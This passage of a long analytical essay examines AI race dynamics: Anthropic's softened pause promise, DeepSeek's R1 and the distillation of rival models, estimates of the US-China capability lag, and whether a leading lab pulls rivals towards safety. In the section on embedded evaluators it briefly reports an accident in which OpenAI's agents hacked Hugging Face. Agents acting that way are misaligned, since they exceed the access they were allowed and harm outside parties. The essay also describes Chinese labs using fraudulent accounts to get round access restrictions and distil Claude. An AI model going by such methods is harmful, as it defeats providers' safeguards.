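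Nobody has shown that the real policies influenced one another in this way. Google DeepMind published its conditions in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but it had warned of such a change from early on and did not cite either company's clause. GovAI was more worried that other developers would go on to use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

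### Whether such a promise is worth having

Defenders of the change argue that if one company paused while rivals carried on at full speed, the pause would barely delay dangerous AI, and the company with the best safeguards would lose customers, staff and influence. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Gan's race model only partly supports the defenders, because one lab's restraint in the model still produced about a quarter of the safety gain of a rule for everyone.

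They can also argue that a conditional promise gives rivals a better incentive, because a competitor gains nothing by reciprocating if Anthropic will be careful whatever happens. A promise to match the safety of careful competitors gives each of them some reason to join in. This only works if rivals can show that they are careful. Anthropic's second scenario requires *all* of them to do so, so a single secretive or reckless company can stop the promise from applying. If each close rival had an 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, independently of the others, three rivals would all succeed about 51% of the time and five only about 33%.

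Critics reply that a safety promise is most valuable when competition makes it hard to keep. A promise tied to a clear lead lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe, cited the withdrawn commitment as one of its reasons. Fortune (2025) reported similar objections to OpenAI's clause when it appeared. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the framework depends heavily on who is in charge, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the safety group's recommendations. This criticism would apply even if OpenAI deleted the clause.

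The critics are right about when the new promise fails, but the old one might have failed then too. Anthropic's board could have revised it quickly, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it. It constrained Anthropic because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Anthropic has now accepted some of that embarrassment by changing the promise before it had a model that would have tested it, and GovAI preferred this honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But if Anthropic later decides to go ahead in a close race, it will no longer appear to be breaking a promise, so employees, customers and journalists will find it harder to object.

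Anthropic has also shown that it can wait when no commitment requires it to. In April 2026 it added a reminder to the policy that it was free to pause in any circumstances. On November 30 Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that he called the decision proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors did not appear to object to the short delay.

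In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He did not make that promise conditional on what rivals did, or name a test result that would change his mind. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

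## DeepSeek, copied models and the argument about China

One of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay applies only while the company has a significant lead, so it matters how long a lead lasts. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, only four months earlier. R1 was free for anyone to download, and DeepSeek reported that it matched the full version of o1 on several well-known tests. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia had the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

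### What went into R1

DeepSeek drew on other companies' work and on its own:

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| The transformer | Google researchers, in a 2017 paper |
| Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps | Google researchers, in a 2022 paper |
| Proof that training a model to reason pays off at large scale | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 |
| GRPO, the training method | DeepSeek, February 2024 |
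| V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1 | DeepSeek, December 2024 |

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But it published charts showing that o1 improved the longer it trained with reinforcement learning and the longer it spent on each problem. Competitors could learn from the charts that the approach kept working as both were increased. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview.

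Ten weeks was too little time for DeepSeek to have started from nothing. It had described a training method called GRPO, and used it to train a model in mathematics, seven months before o1 came out. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. If the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once, the correct answer scores 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more likely, because it beat the average by 0.75, and the wrong ones slightly less likely.

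When DeepSeek applied this method to V3 without any worked examples, the model's score on a difficult American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek probably learned from OpenAI's o1 how far to push a method it already had. Nobody knows how much longer DeepSeek would have taken to try this without o1.

DeepSeek's engineering also made the work affordable. Its attention design uses only 5% to 13% of the memory that attention usually needs, and its models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. DeepSeek had a strong reason to economise because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the journalist Lily Yu in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

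### How distillation works

A follower can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another:

1. The follower writes a large number of prompts about a skill it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards the poor answers.
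4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word.
5. It can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A lab that distils its own model can give the student model more information than an outside customer can. If the teacher model assigns a 70% chance to "rain" as the next word, 25% to "snow" and 5% to "hail", the lab can train the student on all three numbers. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen word, so their student model needs more examples to learn the same thing.

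DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a test of how much distillation helps. Its researchers took a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it with reinforcement learning, after which it scored 47% on the maths competition. When they instead trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with R1, it scored 72.6%. They concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

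Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

### The accusations

Accusations against DeepSeek began soon after it released R1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of this, but neither Sacks nor OpenAI gave figures.

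OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. According to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and said people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three Chinese labs:

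| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, using tools and computers, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and using tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It identified the labs from IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers.

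Anthropic also said that when it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic identified the culprit correctly, its release gave a competitor better training material.

DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning to make R1. In a September 2025 Nature paper and the material published with it, its researchers said they had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly. The denial predates the 2026 accusations and does not cover Claude. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a political response to those accusations, calling them part of "a new round of technology controls" that reflected American unease about China's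 progress.

The evidence that distillation happened is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped. Anthropic did not publish the data behind its identifications, so outsiders cannot check them. It wrote that the labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but did not say which released models had benefited or by how much. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, and its 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. A small set of well-chosen examples can still be valuable, particularly if the model being copied is used to grade answers.

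The claim about R1 is weaker. Mahmood (2026) told the House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack", and pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data. But external data need not come from OpenAI, and OpenAI had hidden the part of o1's output that DeepSeek would have wanted most.

Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would also hold back its competitors. Readers therefore have reason to want to see the data, although OpenAI, Google and the White House have made similar accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic was not in a strong position to complain about others taking material without permission, because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

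### How far behind Chinese models are

The frontier lag is how long a follower takes to match a capability the leader has already shown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates it by combining many tests into a single capability score. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, it calculated how long ago the best American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day. The lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook the original GPT-4.

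A second study by Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Between January and late May 2026, open models were four months behind on average. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good as the leader, given the uncertainty in the scores. The lag was six months when Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leader's.

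The average difference in that study was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that progress also comes in jumps. The lag therefore depends on whether one compares a follower with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a line drawn through all the leaders.

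CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting the formula to all the results puts every model on a single scale. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them are not public:

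| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, a maths contest | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek appears to have caught up on the maths contest alone, but the gap is much larger on the two tests whose questions developers could not simply practise on. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in finding that America is ahead, but it also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it less likely that its test setup was faulty.

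DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, may be more pessimistic than CAISI. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that minutes of an investor meeting put the company 12 to 18 months behind the leading American labs in July 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that the minutes were real. Egypt Independent quoted Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, as saying that the gap "may be widening".

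| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and best Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best closed and best open-weight models | 4 to 6 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Unconfirmed minutes in Zhang, July 2026 | Leading American labs and DeepSeek | 12 to 18 months |

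The gap can look smaller as a percentage than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% difference between the best US and Chinese models, citing Stanford's AI Index. That is compatible with a seven-month lag if scores rise only a few points in several months.

All these comparisons leave out models that labs withhold. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. If American labs hold back more than Chinese labs do, the true gap is larger. Test scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which matters if those copies are doing research or searching for security flaws.

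The lag shows how long Chinese labs take to match a result after someone else has reached it. It doesn't show how long they would have needed if nobody had, so it also can't show how much the earlier work sped them up. Liang made a similar distinction in 2024, when he told Yu that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation."

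### How American labs responded to R1

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman posted on X that R1 was impressive, especially for its price. He called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases," openly saying that a Chinese lab had made OpenAI move faster.

It is harder to find a release that OpenAI clearly brought forward. It launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, four days later, but Altman had said on January 17, before R1 came out, that the model would be ready in about two weeks. OpenAI released its research tool, Deep Research, on February 2, but outsiders don't know when it had planned to release it.

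R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's secrecy. In early February the company began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and Altman credited R1 for the change. He also said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and that August it released its first open-weight language model in more than five years. Both changes help developers that are following OpenAI, whose lead had already helped DeepSeek go faster.

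Amodei drew a different lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month. He argued that V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost roughly fitted the usual fall in prices. He considered R1 less of an innovation than V3, because several companies could by then add reasoning to a good model. For him, the important question was whether China could get the millions of chips that he expected the best models of 2026 and 2027 to need. If it could not, he thought the United States might gain at least a temporary lead and perhaps a lasting one.

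He repeated the case in a statement that Anthropic published in October 2025, writing that the real danger to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips", not state laws on AI safety. Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but it also gives up revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control. His remedy, unlike Altman's, did not require anyone to release a model sooner.

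### What DeepSeek's founder says he wants

People who say American labs must race usually assume that Chinese labs will pursue AGI whatever anyone else does. Liang's statements largely support this. "Our destination is AGI," he told Yu, adding that China should contribute to innovation instead of "freeriding". He planned to keep DeepSeek's models open because he thought secrecy protects a company only temporarily and even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up.

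DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, denied trying to start a race. When DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies cut theirs, and Liang said this surprised him. A price war can begin without anyone intending it, and the same may be true of a race to build better models.

If the leaked transcript is accurate, Liang more recently told investors that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company build the one after it, and called this the fastest route to AGI (Momentum Asia, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, 2026). After remarks attributed to him spread online, DeepSeek reportedly told potential investors that it was suspending its next funding round (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026).

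ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found that Liang did not sound like he was in a hurry. He said his researchers rarely worked overtime and spent about half their hours on their own projects. But the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of discussion, which offers no reassurance that DeepSeek would slow down for safety. Even if Liang is in no hurry, the Chinese government or DeepSeek's competitors may be.

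### Whether China forces American labs to race

The argument is that China will build very powerful AI anyway and its government might use it for cyberattacks, surveillance or war, so American labs must build it first. This resembles Altman's 2015 case for a rival to Google. Goldstein thinks a worldwide pause is impossible without Beijing, and he sees Beijing's interest in safeguards largely as an attempt to reduce America's advantage. He also warns that the American lead may not last, because it rests mainly on computing power.

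For now, American labs have far more computing power than Chinese labs. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projected that this would grow to 141,000 by early 2028. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in July and used about a twentieth of American labs' computing power to get comparable results.

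China cannot close the gap quickly with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a vital component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. Together, these ratios put Nvidia's output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Software for Chinese chips is also unreliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

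But China has sources of chips besides Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips".

The compute gap makes it less likely that China would race far ahead if American labs slowed a little. Whether racing widens America's lead depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and a Chinese lab seven months later. The American lab then doubles its speed:

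| | American lab arrives | Chinese lab arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| Chinese lab copies and stays 7 months behind | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Chinese lab's speed does not change | Month 12 | Month 31 | 19 months |

In the middle row, racing doesn't widen the United States' lead, and everyone loses a year of preparation. The real world is probably somewhere between the last two rows. R1 and the distillation campaigns suggest that followers speed up when leaders do, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier even as American companies spent far more on chips. But Tang's remark and the chip shortage suggest that Chinese companies may not be able to keep up indefinitely.

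The best reply to the objection about a leaking lead is that a seven-month lead could become much more valuable. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a lab could make as much progress in seven months as it now makes in two years. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries about distillation for this reason, because copying American models could help Chinese developers just as AI-assisted research speeds up. This is a good reason to protect models and chips, but a weaker one to release new models faster, since a competitor can distil only a model it can get answers from.

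American labs face more pressure from each other than from China. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, the best models from Google and Anthropic were about three points behind OpenAI's best, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was almost eight points behind. Google declared a code red because of OpenAI, and OpenAI later declared one because of Google. A lab that slowed down would probably lose customers to an American competitor before it lost the lead to a Chinese one.

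A long pause by American labs alone would be riskier. Suppose they stopped for a year while Chinese labs, seven months behind, continued at full speed. If the Chinese labs kept that speed after catching up, they would end the year five months ahead. If they slowed to half speed because they had nobody left to copy, they would end it two and a half months ahead. American pressure could make the five-month lead more likely. In an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, which Fudan University also posted, a scholar named Cai argued that such pressure would push China to stop following America's closed models and compete through a worldwide network of open ones.

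Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, but the American lead is shorter than that by most of these estimates. American labs could use a few months of their lead for safety work without falling behind. To take longer, they would need a larger lead, or Chinese labs would have to slow down too, so some of the 2026 proposals for pacing AI also address coordination with China.

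## Anthropic's claim that a leading lab can pull rivals towards safety

Amodei also has a reason for staying ahead that is unrelated to China. He believes a lab at the frontier can make the whole industry more careful through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the leader's safety practices. If he is right, this benefit might make up for the leading lab's part in speeding up the AI race.

### How Amodei thinks good practices spread

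In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes three ways Anthropic can pull rivals towards safety. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so competitors have a reason to adopt similar practices. Anthropic's detailed public analyses of risk can help the public oversee the industry.

Amodei is most specific about hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have said this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it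 because nobody directs it.

Competition for researchers can push a rival towards safer practices even if it doesn't care about safety. If it loses three good researchers to a lab that publishes its test results, it may publish its own to avoid losing a fourth. But this pressure only applies to practices that recruits hear about, and a rival may not copy a practice that would hurt it more than losing a few researchers.

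Outsiders cannot check the hiring story, because the conversations are private and Amodei names neither X nor the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The other company would then overestimate how much recruits care about X. It might still adopt X, but could drop it once it noticed the mistake.

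In the same part of the essay where Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, he writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can "pull others upward with more force". In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, but less powerfully.

Anthropic has sometimes made this claim more strongly. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about the company, one of which was that it had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply from Amodei, who called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. If safety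 work were impossible from second place, Anthropic would have to lead however much that sped up the race, but if it is only harder, as the footnote implies, Anthropic could choose to keep a smaller lead.

### Scaling policies

Anthropic's best-known export is the scaling policy, a company's published plan for which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
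| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish similar plans |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs, and xAI publishes a draft |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish such plans |

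OpenAI followed within three months and used a similar structure, which fits Amodei's account. But the British government was also asking labs for written safety policies that autumn, ahead of its AI summit in November. The idea did not come only from Anthropic, since METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, had been encouraging developers to write such policies.

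Government influence explains the later adopters better than competition for recruits does. The companies at the Seoul summit had agreed to publish their safety plans by the next summit, in February 2025, and several did so that month. Companies competing for recruits would have had no reason to publish at the same time. Since then, the law has given large developers a reason to keep a plan regardless of how others view it.

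Still, Anthropic's example is hard to separate from government pressure. The Seoul promises followed the same pattern of thresholds and safeguards as the existing policies, and officials might have asked for something vaguer if no company had shown that such a plan could work. Amodei also says Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. It seems that Anthropic supplied much of the template and governments made most of the industry use it.

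Anthropic's policy has since become less strict about pausing, and Calvin complained that Anthropic was also the first company to add a separate, weaker framework for complying with the law. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A practice can therefore spread to every major lab while its promises weaken.

### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many of the features match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

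In June 2024, OpenAI published its own sparse autoencoder research, which found 16 million features in GPT-4. The next month, Google DeepMind released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. No law required either company to publish this work.

However, another group of researchers had published similar results on language models a few weeks before Anthropic did. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had also done such work at Google and OpenAI before co-founding the company. Both labs already knew the field well and might have reached the same technique somewhat later.

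The size of the model matters for Amodei's argument. Anthropic's 2023 paper studied a tiny single-layer network that a university could have trained. Anthropic also wasn't in the lead when it published the paper or its scaling policy, since GPT-4 was ahead of Claude both times, yet both practices spread.

Labs can copy a method without making anyone safer. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests. The research was still useful because other labs learned what the tool could and couldn't do, but counting the labs that adopted it would overstate its effect on risk.

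### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training and talk to staff, whereas most outside testers saw only a nearly finished model. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them and compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's employees.

On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do what Anthropic had pledged to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge. It is the clearest recent case of a rival matching Anthropic, and it happened when Anthropic was at or near the front of the AI race.

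What the two companies then did was less similar:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 15 | Agreements announced November 16 |
| Evaluators | METR; also working with SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Limited to agreed areas |
| Known team or length | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |

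Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" at OpenAI, but also the evaluators' right to explain publicly the limits they worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

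OpenAI's programme has two other explanations. One is the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its programme as keeping that promise and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. The other is the July accident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI would therefore have had good reason to let evaluators in sooner even if Anthropic had done nothing.

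Anthropic's pledge best explains why Altman made his so quickly. The accord and the accident probably did more than Anthropic's example to turn his pledge into a working programme, but OpenAI still did not offer the full access it had promised.

The value of the practice is also disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up the field, which might solve the staffing problem but makes the question of independence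 harder.

### Practices that rivals did not copy

Amodei's reply to Calvin lists things Anthropic did for safety in the past year at a high commercial cost. They include strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of its Mythos model, a clash with the Pentagon, and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Rivals have been quicker to publish policies than to copy sacrifices like these. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has been withdrawing its support for export controls.

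OpenAI slowed down its Astra model four months after Anthropic held back Mythos. But OpenAI's own accident and existing safety framework explain that decision well enough without any influence from Anthropic.

On military work, the industry moved in a direction that safety reviewers disliked. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it still had limits, but it too had dropped its earlier ban.

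The index also contains some support for Amodei's claim. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment by testing for more dangers and working with more outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. A race to the top would produce changes like these, but so would new laws. Over the same period xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, so any such race had little effect on at least one American competitor.

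Some companies also disagree about what good safety practice is. Mistral, a French developer that came last in the index, told Axios that the grading penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A lab with this view will not copy Anthropic's safety practices, even if Anthropic is far ahead.

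### How much influence would make up for the speed

Suppose Lab L brings dangerous AI forward by *a* months, and each month of safety work would have removed a fraction *h* of the remaining risk of catastrophe. To leave the world no worse off, L has to reduce everyone's risk by

1 − (1 − h)^a.

With invented values, the reduction L needs is:

| Risk removed by a month of safety work | L speeds AI up by 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
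|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 21.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 46.0% |

In the middle of the table, the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without L. L takes away six months of safety work, which raises the risk to 22.6%. L therefore has to cut the risk by 11.4% of its new value to get it back to 20%.

Now suppose the labs that copy L's practices account for 60% of the total risk, and the practices cut each lab's risk by 30%. L's influence then cuts the total by 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The risk ends up at 18.5%, so the world is better off with L.

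If the others adopt a weaker version that works half as well, as OpenAI may have done with embedded evaluators, the cut is only 9% and the risk ends up at 20.5%, so L has made things worse. The result is the same if the practices work fully but laws or accidents would have produced half of their effect anyway. With a 9% cut, L lowers the risk overall only if it sped AI up by less than about 4.7 months.

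Nobody knows any of these numbers for Anthropic, and modest changes in them turn a benefit into a harm. The value of a month matters most when L's acceleration is large. The most neglected unknown is probably how much rivals would have done without L, because a lab tends to take credit for every practice it started. L can also earn some credit without influencing anyone if its models are safer than those of the company that would otherwise have taken its place.

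Amodei's view that his track record "validates the overall strategy" would need evidence about both the strategy's benefits and its harms. In his essay and his reply to Calvin, he gives examples of sacrifice and influence but does not estimate by how many months Anthropic's lead has sped up the race.

### The objection that rivals join both races

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards "the top". Whether this is a good trade depends on how much safety the standards at the top provide. If careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe, spreading them widely could be worth some lost time. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is much harder than that and that Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". In the example above, the practices would then remove far less than 30%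 of the risk, even if everyone adopted them in full.

He also argues from Amodei's own footnote that if the race to the top works from behind, Anthropic could pursue it from second place, or tied for first, and put less pressure on everyone else to speed up.

In the invented example, suppose L would speed AI up by two months in second place instead of six as leader. Taking second place then lowers the risk below the 18.5% it would be with L leading, provided L keeps more than about 62% of the influence it would have had as leader. If L keeps less, the risk is higher. Amodei writes in a footnote that the mechanism works "not quite as powerfully" from behind, which sounds like more than 62%, but his phrase from October, "hugely more effective", sounds like less.

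The record is mixed. Scaling policies and interpretability methods spread when Anthropic was behind OpenAI, which supports Mowshowitz's view. Altman matched the pledge on evaluators much faster than OpenAI had produced a scaling policy, which supports Amodei's view, but a pledge takes less work than a policy, and OpenAI had just had a serious accident. Aiming for second place is also risky for a lab that needs investors and top researchers, because it could easily end up fifth. The argument over Claude 3 showed that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a lab was keeping to such a plan.

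Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese labs better models to distil, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He gives no figures, and someone who worked inside one lab can only partly see why others sped up.

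Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead. Zarkesh thinks this gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because a kinder view of them would make its own acceleration harder to defend. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) concludes that a lab's example has little effect on companies that do not trust it.

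This objection is strongest for practices that need cooperation, such as agreeing on a common pace, and weaker for those that spread through hiring, since a company can dislike Anthropic and still want to stop losing recruits to it. Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its precedents on safety and transparency, its published research and its recent sacrifices. Fortune (2026) reported a harsher view from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in September. He said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety.

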